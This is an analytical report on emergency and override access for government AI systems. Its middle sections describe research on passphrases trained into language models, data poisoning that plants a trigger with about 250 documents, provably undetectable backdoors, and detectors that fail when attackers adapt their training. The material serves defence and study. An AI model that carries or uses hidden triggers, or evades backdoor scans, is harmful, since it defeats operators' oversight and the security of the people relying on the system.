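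The assumption that someone can repair the harm fails when an intruder copies data. If an intruder downloads the model weights or a claimant's medical history at night, a reviewer may find the download in the log the next morning, but no compensating operation can undo it. The assumption also fails for a missile launch, which cannot be reversed.

Other cases are less clear. The agency can ask for a wrong payment back, though the recipient may have spent it. It can restore an altered medical report from a backup, but by then it may have refused the claim and the claimant may have lost her flat. As in Povey's password-file problem, restoring the data doesn't undo what people did while it was wrong.

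So a reviewer needs both enough time and a way to reverse the act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI agents that write and run software, recommends testing this. The tester takes a real action, checks whether the person named as accountable can stop and reverse it, and records the point after which intervention no longer works. For the payment agents, that point might be when the bank accepts a batch, while for a copied file it comes as soon as the file leaves the agency's network.

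A supervisor can safely wait until afterwards to review an engineer's decision to halt the payment agents. But if an AI system warns a base of incoming drones, switching it off for ten minutes could kill people, so an agency would need to protect the off switch much more carefully.

### How many custodians?

Threshold approval puts a number on the balance. Suppose n custodians each hold a share of an emergency credential, and any k of them can open access together. When an emergency comes, each is unreachable with probability u. Over a year, say, a thief obtains each custodian's share with probability c. If these events are independent, the chance of a lockout is the chance that fewer than k custodians are reachable:

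$$P(\text{lockout}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} (1-u)^i u^{n-i}$$

The chance of a compromise is the chance that the thief gets at least k shares:

$$P(\text{compromise}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} c^i (1-c)^{n-i}$$

This example has five custodians, with u = 0.2 and c = 0.05. If access needs two of them, a lockout happens when nobody is reachable (0.2⁵, or 0.03%) or when exactly one person is (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.64%), for a total of 0.67%. The other values are calculated the same way.

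| Custodians needed (of 5) | Chance of lockout | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.00003% |

Requiring a second person cuts the risk of compromise by a factor of ten and keeps the risk of lockout below 1%. Requiring all five would be foolish in an emergency system, because the credential would fail in two emergencies out of three.

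The choice between two and three custodians depends on how bad each outcome is. The agency also has to estimate how often emergencies happen, because the lockout figure is per emergency and the compromise figure is per year. With one emergency a year, moving from two custodians to three adds 5.1 percentage points of lockout risk and removes 2.1 points of compromise risk. This is worthwhile if a compromise would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a lockout. With one emergency every ten years, it is worthwhile even if a compromise would do only a quarter as much harm. With one emergency a year, letting any one custodian act alone makes sense only if a lockout is more than about 30 times as bad as a compromise. That could be true for a halt button, but probably not for access to the weights.

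In theory, an agency can reduce both risks by adding custodians. With seven custodians and a threshold of three, the formula gives a 0.47% chance of lockout and a 0.38% chance of compromise, both lower than with five custodians and a threshold of two.

The benefit of splitting a credential among seven custodians depends on their failing independently. If all seven receive requests through the same phone network, one outage makes all of them unreachable. If they keep their shares in the same password manager, one break-in exposes every share. They may also work in the same building, fall for the same fraudulent email, or obey the same boss when he tells them to approve something.

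Suppose a shared outage has a 2% chance of coinciding with the emergency and a shared theft has a 1% chance of happening in the year. When three of five custodians are required, the chance of lockout rises from 5.8% to 7.7%, and the chance of compromise rises almost tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.1%. Changing k or adding custodians cannot bring lockout below 2% or compromise below 1%, because the shared events affect all the custodians at once. The agency would do better to give two custodians satellite phones, or to store the shares in different places, than to recruit another custodian. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which is to minimise the mechanisms that all users depend on, leads to similar advice.

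The figures for u and c are invented for illustration. An agency could measure u by calling its custodians at three in the morning a few times a year. Estimating c would be much harder, since a successful theft may go unnoticed.

### What each design needs during the emergency

Threshold approval is one of four common ways to arrange emergency access. The four differ most in what has to be working when someone needs access.

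| Design | What must work during the emergency | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing privilege | The administrator's usual login | One administrator's login, at any hour |
| Sealed credential | A person who can get to the safe, and a system that accepts the credential without the usual login service | The credential or a copy of it |
| Threshold approval | Enough custodians, a way to contact them, and a way to combine their approvals | Enough shares or approvals |
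| Just-in-time access | The request service, the login to it, and any approvers | An account that can make requests, plus any approval required |

When the benefits agency's login server crashes, standing privilege is useless if administrators log in through that server, and just-in-time access probably fails too. A sealed credential for a local account works, provided that the password is current and someone can open the safe. When the payment agents run away, the login server still works, but fetching the envelope from a safe across town might take half an hour, during which the agents would make 1,200 wrong payments. A standing credential that can only halt the agents is much better in that case.

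*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that standing privilege kept for emergencies is fundamentally flawed and often contributes to the incidents it is meant to solve. It cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used a highly privileged account. The paper instead recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and only let their holders request temporary access. Each request alerts the security team and needs approval from several people.

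Requiring approval protects well against theft, because a stolen account gives the thief nothing until the approvers agree. However, it is weak as a last way in, because the outage that creates the emergency may also disable the request service or cut off the approvers.

An agency can combine designs, using just-in-time access for most work and a sealed credential for when that fails. Suppose the just-in-time service has a 10% chance of failing in an emergency and the sealed credential a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, both fail together only 0.5% of the time. But a thief needs to defeat only one of them. If he has a 1% chance of defeating the service and a 2% chance of stealing the credential, he gets in almost 3% of the time. Each added route multiplies the chance of lockout by its own failure rate and adds roughly its own chance of compromise to the total. The first backup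 therefore makes lockout much less likely, but a third or fourth may reduce that risk only slightly while giving a thief another way in.

### Access reserved for the authorities

The best-known argument against deliberate back doors comes from a dispute over encryption. Police and intelligence agencies wanted companies to keep a way to read encrypted messages and phones with a warrant, usually called exceptional access. In *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), fifteen computer scientists and security experts argued that companies could not provide this access safely on the scale that governments wanted.

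Abelson and colleagues objected partly to stored keys. Modern messaging services increasingly delete each encryption key after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. If an escrow agent, a third party that holds keys for the authorities, kept a key to all this traffic, whoever stole it could read everything encrypted under it, including old messages. Exceptional access would also make software more complicated and so more prone to flaws. Testing would be harder than usual because the police would want to use the feature secretly. They also pointed to lawful wiretap systems that intruders had taken over.

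The paper also argues that the rapid access the police wanted would make it impractical to keep such a valuable key offline or split it among several people, as security engineers normally would. This closely matches the threshold example. In terms of the formula, the police wanted very few lockouts, which meant a low k and a high risk of compromise.

James Comey, then director of the FBI, rejected the comparison with a back door. He said that he wanted "the front door, with clarity and transparency" and a court order, and that companies should build in access from the start instead of patching it in later. David Cameron, then British prime minister, argued that no means of communication should be beyond the reach of a signed warrant. Both arguments address who may lawfully use the access, but not how a system could distinguish a police officer from a thief with the same key.

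In a more technical reply from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, Levy and Robinson's *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018) criticized the lack of detail in the discussion and offered six principles. *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office* confirmed that the British government had adopted them as the basis for its engagement on the subject. A coalition of civil society groups, researchers and companies objected in an open letter, which Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019) reproduces. The coalition said the proposal would let governments force a messaging platform to silently add a police participant to a group chat or call.

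Adding hidden participants would avoid a master key to old messages, which answers part of the objection. But the platform would need a tool for adding them, and an intruder who took over that tool could listen too. Schneier (2019), in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, wrote that almost all technologists in computer security and cryptography thought eavesdropping features made systems less secure. He co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, so he was not a neutral judge.

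Only some of this applies to an administrator's emergency account. A powerful credential attracts thieves in either case, and splitting custody still slows access. But the scale is much smaller. Abelson and colleagues were worried about thousands of police agencies in many countries, while the benefits agency has one system and perhaps five custodians. They acknowledged that many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' encrypted devices, and said the difficulty was in extending this practice worldwide. An agency also has no reason to hide its emergency logins from its own security team, so each login can trigger an alarm.

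The benefits of back-door access also differ. An encrypted messaging service works for its users without police access, but the benefits agency may be unable to pay anyone until an administrator gets back into its system.

The argument becomes stronger again when a supplier is involved. Suppose one company provides the AI system for forty government agencies, and its engineers use the same support key for all of them. The key is valuable to anyone who wants to attack any of the forty. Many people also need it at short notice, so the company will be reluctant to split it or lock it in a safe. This is quite close to what Abelson and colleagues warned about. It would be much less similar if each agency had a separate key that worked only while that agency had a repair session open.

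## Laboratory experiments: secret passphrases trained into a model

Safes, custodians and approval rules protect a login that controls access to an AI system. A trigger phrase works as a credential inside the model, and no login server or account list records it. The experiments described here all used laboratory models in which researchers had planted the phrases, and none involved a system in government use.

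A language model calculates which word fragment is likely to come next, given everything in its input. The input is one long text combining the agency's standing instructions, any documents and the user's question. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs resemble a set of examples. If the examples show full answers when the input contains a certain phrase and refusals otherwise, the model learns the connection much as it learns to answer French questions in French, without any line of code that compares the phrase with a stored password.

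A builder can also try to set up a passphrase without training, by writing a password rule into the model's standing instructions. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested this method and gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused a user who had supplied the correct phrase. A model can therefore lock out an authorised user even when every server is working, unlike an ordinary login, which compares two strings and gets the same result every time.

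### How a phrase differs from an account

Suppose the benefits agency trains its model to discuss fraud-detection methods only with investigators who type a secret phrase. Unlike an investigator's ordinary account, the phrase doesn't identify who is using it, so the model gives the same answer to an investigator, a colleague who saw the phrase on her screen, and a thief.

The login server records each login as a separate event, but the serving software handles a question containing the phrase like any other question. The agency could store all questions and answers, but anyone who reads the logs could then copy the phrase. It could also program the serving software to raise an alarm whenever a phrase the agency chose appears, but that would not detect a phrase somebody else planted.

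An administrator can set an account to expire, but a passphrase trained into a model's weights has no expiry date unless someone builds one into the surrounding software. Revoking the phrase is harder still, because the agency has to retrain the model, check that the old phrase no longer works, and replace every copy. Copies stolen before the retraining will still accept it. The retraining itself may also fail. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, an account of a US intelligence research programme, that current methods can't guarantee the complete removal of a back door from a model.

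The agency could avoid some of these problems by never giving investigators the phrase. The serving software would check each investigator's normal login and then add the phrase to her question. This would restore named users, logs and expiry dates, but the phrase would become a hard-coded credential on the server, and an investigator who got the model to repeat its instructions might see it.

### SudoLM

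Companies usually train a model to refuse certain requests from everyone, as Anthropic has done with Claude. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected in *SudoLM* that this also withholds information from people qualified to use it, such as doctors asking about prescription drugs. A builder could make a separate model for each group of users, but would have to train and maintain them all. A filter outside the model might refuse too much, because a single answer could mix public and restricted knowledge. An agency whose staff hold different clearances might therefore want one model that gives restricted information only to users who enter a secret key.

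A trained key is useful mainly for restricting access to knowledge stored in the model's weights. The agency has less need for one if the restricted information is in documents, because it can keep those in its data store and use ordinary database permissions to control which ones the serving software fetches.

Liu and colleagues divided a model's knowledge into a public part, K_pub, and a privileged part, K_priv. For a question x, the model should behave as follows:

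$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{draws on } K_{\text{pub}} \text{ and } K_{\text{priv}} & \text{if the key is present} \\ \text{draws on } K_{\text{pub}} \text{ only} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues trained a model to answer privileged questions only when they came with a key, a string of ten random word fragments that a user was unlikely to type by accident. For each training question, the researchers supplied a preferred answer and a rejected one. When a privileged question came with the key, they marked the full answer as preferred and the refusal as rejected. Without the key, they reversed the labels. Training then made the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Companies use the same technique, direct preference optimisation, for ordinary safety training. The researchers described their key as a back-door trigger put to good use.

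The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights. In one test they locked all medical questions behind a passphrase. They used about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors and held back a fifth for evaluation. All three models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. The lock did little damage to their other abilities. The Llama 3 model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 65.2 to 63.9, compared with 64.3 after ordinary medical training without a lock.

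The other test locked facts about 20 of 200 invented authors, and the models chose correctly 94.8% to 98.1% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9%. The scores of such comparison models show that the test had ten questions deserving an answer for every one deserving a refusal. The Llama 3 model answered 95.30% of the questions it should have answered (its recall), and 98.88% of the answers it gave were ones it should have given (its precision). The share of locked questions that it answered without the key was therefore about

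$$10 \times 0.9530 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.9888} - 1\right) \approx 0.11$$

or 11%. The same calculation gives 17% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 1% for the larger. So the lock worked well for a whole subject but leaked badly, in two models out of three, for selected facts within one.

Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys, ten at each of three lengths, and reported that the models refused every privileged question. They concluded that only an exact match gives access. Thirty random strings are weak evidence for this, since they would share almost nothing with the real key and reveal little about a key with one fragment wrong. The perfect result is also hard to reconcile with the leaks in the author test.

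The paper acknowledges that the key is fixed, that it allows only two levels of access, and that a leaked key would expose the privileged knowledge. A single key that unlocks all of that knowledge also conflicts with the principle of least privilege.

Someone who has the model's weights may not need the passphrase. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that such a person can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it shows the locked behaviour. Earlier experiments on password-locked models had recovered hidden abilities from a small number of demonstrations.

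Instead of a passphrase in the question, El Feghali and colleagues used a key that specifies how to rearrange about 5% of a model's weights. The published model has only its public abilities, and an operator who applies the key gets the restricted ones too. They taught a model 400 invented biographies this way, and it recited all of them with the key and none without it. To simulate an attack, they trained the public version on half of the biographies, but this recovered none of the other half. Applying up to 90% of the key also recovered almost nothing.

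The researchers also built a version with three clearance levels, each including the access of the levels below it. Users can't learn this kind of key from a conversation, because nobody types it there. But the largest model had only 650 million weights, and the design has no cryptographic proof of security. Training has to account for the rearrangement from the start, so replacing a leaked key would apparently mean retraining the model.

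Other researchers have tried to give each user different permissions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered a model's internal calculations towards what the current user may see, without retraining it, and cut permission violations by up to 86.5%. In *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), users have permission labels and the model reasons about whether a request is authorised before it answers. Both designs still need other software to establish who the user is, so they can't replace the ordinary login.

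### Phrases planted by outsiders

SudoLM's builders installed their key on purpose, but companies also train models on text from the public web, where an outsider could publish pages to plant a secret phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

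Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant the behavior, but 100 were not. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

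The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage, and the phrase caused increases of more than 200. If a claimant's medical report at the benefits agency contained such a phrase, the model might produce a meaningless summary, and the caseworker would presumably notice and read the report herself. The phrase can interrupt the service, which could matter a great deal in a military system, but it doesn't give anyone access to restricted functions.

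Souly and colleagues did produce more harmful behaviour, but only by assuming an attacker who could put poisoned examples directly into the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models then complied with harmful requests when the phrase was present and mostly refused when it was absent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples for the Llama model increased from 1,000 to 100,000. A contractor who supplies a company's fine-tuning data might be able to edit it this way, but someone who only runs a website can't.

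The study did not test whether a phrase planted through web text survives the safety training that companies do afterwards. In a related experiment, where the phrase made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The study also did not establish whether complex behaviour, such as an agent misusing its payment token, would need more documents. The results are good evidence that an attacker needs few documents to plant a simple phrase, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant one that unlocks restricted knowledge in a finished product.

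### Back doors that no test can find

A supplier that trains the whole model has far more control than someone who publishes web pages. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a dishonest supplier could hide a back door that no customer would find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out a few minor details an applicant should change to be approved, and it can sell that advice.

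Formally, the classifier h gives each input x the answer 1 or −1. A person with the secret key k can compute a slightly altered input x′ that reverses the answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x; k), \qquad h(x') = -h(x)$$

The back door is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

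The first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A supplier can use signatures to alter a classifier so that a customer who only submits inputs and sees answers cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the back door doesn't enable the customer to make a new one. This makes the back door a much stronger credential than a passphrase, which anyone can reuse after seeing it once. The theorem's guarantee does not cover a customer who can read the weights.

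A second set of results covers customers who can read the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient method of detecting the back door would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. For random Fourier features the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for single-layer networks it is finding a hidden cluster in a random network of points.

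These theorems show that good test results can't rule out a back door in a model from an untrusted supplier, though they don't establish that somebody can hide an undetectable passphrase in the weights of a modern language model. The paper describes three possible defences. The supplier could prove that it trained the model honestly, including how it chose random numbers, but the proof takes considerably more computing than the training and doesn't solve the problem when the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise. The customer could train the model further, but the signature back doors can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a back door, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

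Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result for back doors that a builder installs only through the labels on poisoned examples. The procedure that teaches the model to recognise triggers can teach the defender too. A defender who has full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and get a copy of the rule. If the attacker's model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's overall error rate is at most

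$$\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, who describe a supplier that uses the random numbers or changes the model directly. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that one exists, and an agency that suspects nothing has no triggered examples to learn from.

### Detection in practice

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to find back doors in trained models. Research teams wrote detectors, and NIST and other evaluators ran them on a mix of clean and back-doored models. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights. Others tried to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour, which took more computing but generally worked better on larger models.

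Four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean from back-doored language models in a set where the planted phrases worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable phrases, performance fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept an unreliable phrase. Less reliable triggers don't always defeat detection, though, and they made little difference to most detectors in a separate question-answering test.

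Clean models also caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues described "natural Trojans", accidental shortcuts that a model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts, so the alarm isn't entirely false, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Its weight-reading methods worked best with a reference set of models known to be clean or back-doored, which an agency buying a single model is unlikely to have.

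Microsoft has since built a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It relies on models memorising their poisoned training examples and repeating parts of them when they generate text freely. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output back doors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

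*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was a way of writing about a subject, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the back door. That is a very weak signal, though the test covered only one back door and relatively few texts.

An agency can also check each input as it arrives. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for models with small add-on sets of weights. The detector rejects suspicious inputs and leaves the model unchanged. On 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean inputs, it scored above 96% on both of its main measures. The software can log each rejected input with the user's name, which gives the agency something like a login record.

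Detectors seem to perform much worse when the attacker knows how they work. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read the weights of two small models, without running them, and found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary back doors. When the attacker adapted the training to avoid the scan, the same method found no part of the phrase in 16 attempts. The adapted back doors that Khilar checked still worked every time.

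## Tests and audits of government systems

The detectors in those experiments search for phrases that somebody hid in a model. Testers and auditors of working government systems have mostly found simpler problems, such as unchanged factory passwords, unread logs and a master key left on a desk. Most of the tests and audits described here cover weapons or general government computing, but one audit from 2020 covered AI projects.

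### A back door delivered to the Pentagon

In the early 1970s two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, planted back doors in Multics, a working computer system, to find out whether anyone would notice. Multics was not an AI system; it let many people share one large computer. The Air Force wanted to run it in the Pentagon for people with Secret and Top Secret clearances at the same time, so the system had to keep users with Secret clearance out of the Top Secret users' files. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes the evaluation, which ran from March 1972 to June 1973 on machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York.

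In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, the Multics developer Tom Van Vleck explained that the testers got in through a feature that no longer did anything but handled its inputs incorrectly. This let them make the protected core of the system rewrite part of itself. They installed a tool that could read any file and change any location in memory, and they copied MIT's password file. Van Vleck's code had scrambled the passwords by squaring each one and discarding some of the result. The testers had to try only a few hundred values to reverse this, and at a meeting they handed him his password on a slip of paper.

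Karger and Schell put one back door into the older Multics machine, the 645. It opened only with a password or key, so nobody would set it off by accident or find it in routine testing. Honeywell, the manufacturer, was phasing out the 645 and never distributed the altered software. The second back door went into the development copy for the new model, the 6180. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that the two confirmed Honeywell had shipped it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell had made it harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous.

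The 1974 report contained a brief hint about the second back door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an odd error message revealed it during a security audit at General Motors, which also ran Multics. Van Vleck contradicts this, writing that nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180. Karger and Schell's account is more believable because they planted the back door, name the routine that contained it, and cite a separate description of its discovery.

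A Pentagon administrator who checked every account on the machine would have found nothing wrong, because the back door was inside a program that came from the manufacturer in the usual way. The Pentagon's one defence was a contract that required Honeywell to supply the source code, the human-readable form of the programs, so that staff could inspect it and rebuild the system themselves. Karger and Schell had altered only the compiled form that the machine runs, so a rebuild from clean source would have removed the back door. But they pointed out that an attacker could tamper with the compiler, the program that does the rebuilding, so that it inserted the back door every time and copied the tampering into each new version of itself. Ken Thompson later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in a 1984 lecture.

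Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was better designed than its competitors but not secure. They thought the Air Force could use it in a "benign" setting, where every user was cleared for at least Secret, but not in an open one. For open use, they wanted the developers to restructure the system around a small, tamper-proof core that checks every access to data and is simple enough to prove correct. Most systems of the time didn't check every access, usually because they had bypasses for special software. The best-known bypass was for an IBM maintenance tool nicknamed SUPERZAP, so maintenance access was already a recognised weakness in 1974.

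Honeywell had at first declined to improve Multics, saying that it was secure enough, and the Air Force commissioned the evaluation partly to change the company's mind. Honeywell later added stronger controls, and Multics earned a fairly high government security rating in 1985. The more ambitious rebuild ended after Air Force Systems Command ordered a stop to the Air Force's computer security work in August 1976.

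Karger and Schell also wrote that a team of experts attacking a system can show that weaknesses exist but can't prove that none remain, a limit that applies to all later tests of this kind. They complained that managers whose systems had failed such tests rarely let anyone publish the details.

### Default passwords in weapons

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the Pentagon's own test reports on weapons under development. The tests took place between 2012 and 2017, so they are evidence about an earlier generation of weapons, and they concern weapon systems in general, not AI specifically.

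Testers acting as attackers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons that underwent operational testing in those years. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Several weapons used commercial or free software that still had its default passwords, so the testers looked them up on the internet and gained administrator access to that software. Another system properly limited each user's role, but its parts exchanged unencrypted messages. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in those messages and log in with them.

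One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. This is the most quoted detail in GAO's review, and it probably gets more attention than it deserves. A Pentagon test official told GAO that how long a password takes to break is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying. GAO kept the example only to show how easily the team got in.

The failures to notice intruders are more worrying for anyone who relies on an emergency account, because the usual safeguard is that somebody will see it being used. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another deliberately made its activity conspicuous, and the operators still missed it. In several tests, the logs recorded everything the intruders did, but no operator read them. One system's intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so people had stopped looking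 at it. When a team simulated an attack by rebooting a system, the operators weren't suspicious because that system often crashed.

Weaknesses weren't always fixed after they were found. In one case the developers had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. The officials responsible said they had a solution but hadn't put it in place, and blamed a contractor's error. Weapons are also slow to update. Officials in one programme were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but said that testing a fix fully could take months.

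Developers could still fix these weapons before troops received them, so the results somewhat overstate the weaknesses of finished weapons. But GAO also found that the tests were limited in scope and sophistication, and concluded that the Pentagon didn't know the full extent of the problem. The findings don't show that a foreign government had used the same passwords.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests. In its report for the 2022 fiscal year, the office wrote that years of experience supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Defense Department's networks. This was a general judgement that didn't connect a break-in to any particular credential. DOT&E also said that it had too few people and resources to imitate a foreign state's hackers properly.

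DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out a plan to combine testing by contractors, developers and the military, which have traditionally been separate. The office hopes to find weaknesses earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. Earlier testing could well catch a default password before it is built into a hundred vehicles, but the government would also depend more on tests run by the contractor that chose it.

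Constant software changes also make systems harder to test. In its 2025 findings on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the collection of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations, DOT&E reported that the services' testers couldn't keep up with frequent updates. The services therefore continued to put new capabilities into use without enough testing. An AI system whose supplier replaces the model every few weeks would have the same problem, because testers who had checked the March version would know little about the accounts and keys in the April version.

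Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025 from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". If published reports mention fewer bad passwords in the next few years, the reduction in testing staff may be the reason.

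The public may also find the reports harder to locate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, reported that the Pentagon had removed links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, citing operational security. The files were still online for anyone who knew the address, and POGO published its own links to them.

### The 2020 audit of AI projects

The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined the security of networks and buildings that held the department's AI data and technology. The auditors visited two contractors and one AI project in each of the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force. One contractor worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, and the other for the Strategic Capabilities Office,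 which finds new uses for existing weapons. The audit did not test whether anyone could alter or trick an AI model.

All six sites had at least one weakness.

| Weakness | Where the auditors found it |
|---|---|
| Strong passwords or a second login factor not enforced | Marine Corps, Air Force, Threat Reduction contractor |
| User activity not monitored | Army, Marine Corps, Strategic Capabilities contractor |
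| Idle sessions not locked soon enough | Air Force, both contractors |
| Weak physical security | Army, Marine Corps, Navy, both contractors |
| Network not scanned for vulnerabilities | Threat Reduction contractor |
| Virus scans that skipped subfolders | Strategic Capabilities contractor |

The override credential at the Marine Corps site was a physical master key. Staff normally opened the server room with their electronic identity cards, but the key bypassed the card reader. The auditors found it unattended on a desk. It was supposed to be in a safe, and the chief analyst said he had forgotten to put it back. The server racks inside the room were also unlocked, so anyone who picked up the key could have reached the machines that stored the AI data without the card reader recording the entry.

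The people in charge usually had a reason for their decisions. The same Marine Corps analyst said that his network faced no threat because it wasn't connected to the internet and he trusted the people on the project. The auditors answered that an authorised person could still steal or sabotage the data. Staff at the Air Force site saw little need for protection because they used public data on a network outside the department. The auditors accepted that the data were public but warned that the project might collect sensitive data later and keep the same weak logins.

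Other lapses were oversights. An administrator at the Strategic Capabilities contractor had set workstations to lock after 15 minutes of inactivity but never checked that the setting worked. It didn't, and he fixed it while the auditors were there. The Marine Corps project had no full-time system administrator and gave that as its reason for not monitoring users.

The department's rule for systems without a second login factor was a password of at least 15 characters, with capital and small letters, numbers and symbols. The reason for the length is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a thief has copied a file of scrambled passwords, as the Multics testers did, and can test ten billion guesses a second. The time needed to try every password of eight small letters, and every password of 15 characters from the 94 on a standard keyboard, is

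$$\frac{26^{8}}{10^{10}} \approx 21 \text{ seconds}, \qquad \frac{94^{15}}{10^{10}} \approx 4 \times 10^{19} \text{ seconds}$$

The second figure, more than a trillion years, assumes random characters. "Password12345!!" also satisfies the rule, but a password like that might last less than a second because attackers try words and common patterns first.

A thief without the file has to guess passwords at the login screen, where a system can lock the account after a few wrong attempts. Neither contractor limited attempts properly. The 15-character rule didn't apply to them, because the department let its contractors set their own password length. They had to follow a separate NIST standard for private companies, which required a second factor but set no minimum length.

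The services disputed some of this. The Navy argued that the physical security measure the auditors wanted was an optional addition to NIST's catalogue and that its project didn't need the measure. The auditors replied that the Navy planned to store data from other AI projects at the site, which would need the measure then. The general in charge of the Army's site wrote that the site might not represent the whole Army, and that it held no classified or restricted data, so many of the security rules didn't yet apply.

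The general's first point is fair, because six sites are a very small sample of the department's AI work. Even with a random sample, if only 60% of sites had a weakness, there would be about a 5% chance that all six did (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The audit is good evidence that weaknesses were common, but finding bad passwords at three of the six sites doesn't show that half of all military AI projects had them. The auditors wrote that attackers "could" steal AI data, but didn't report that anyone had. Theft would have been hard to detect at the sites that kept no record of user activity.

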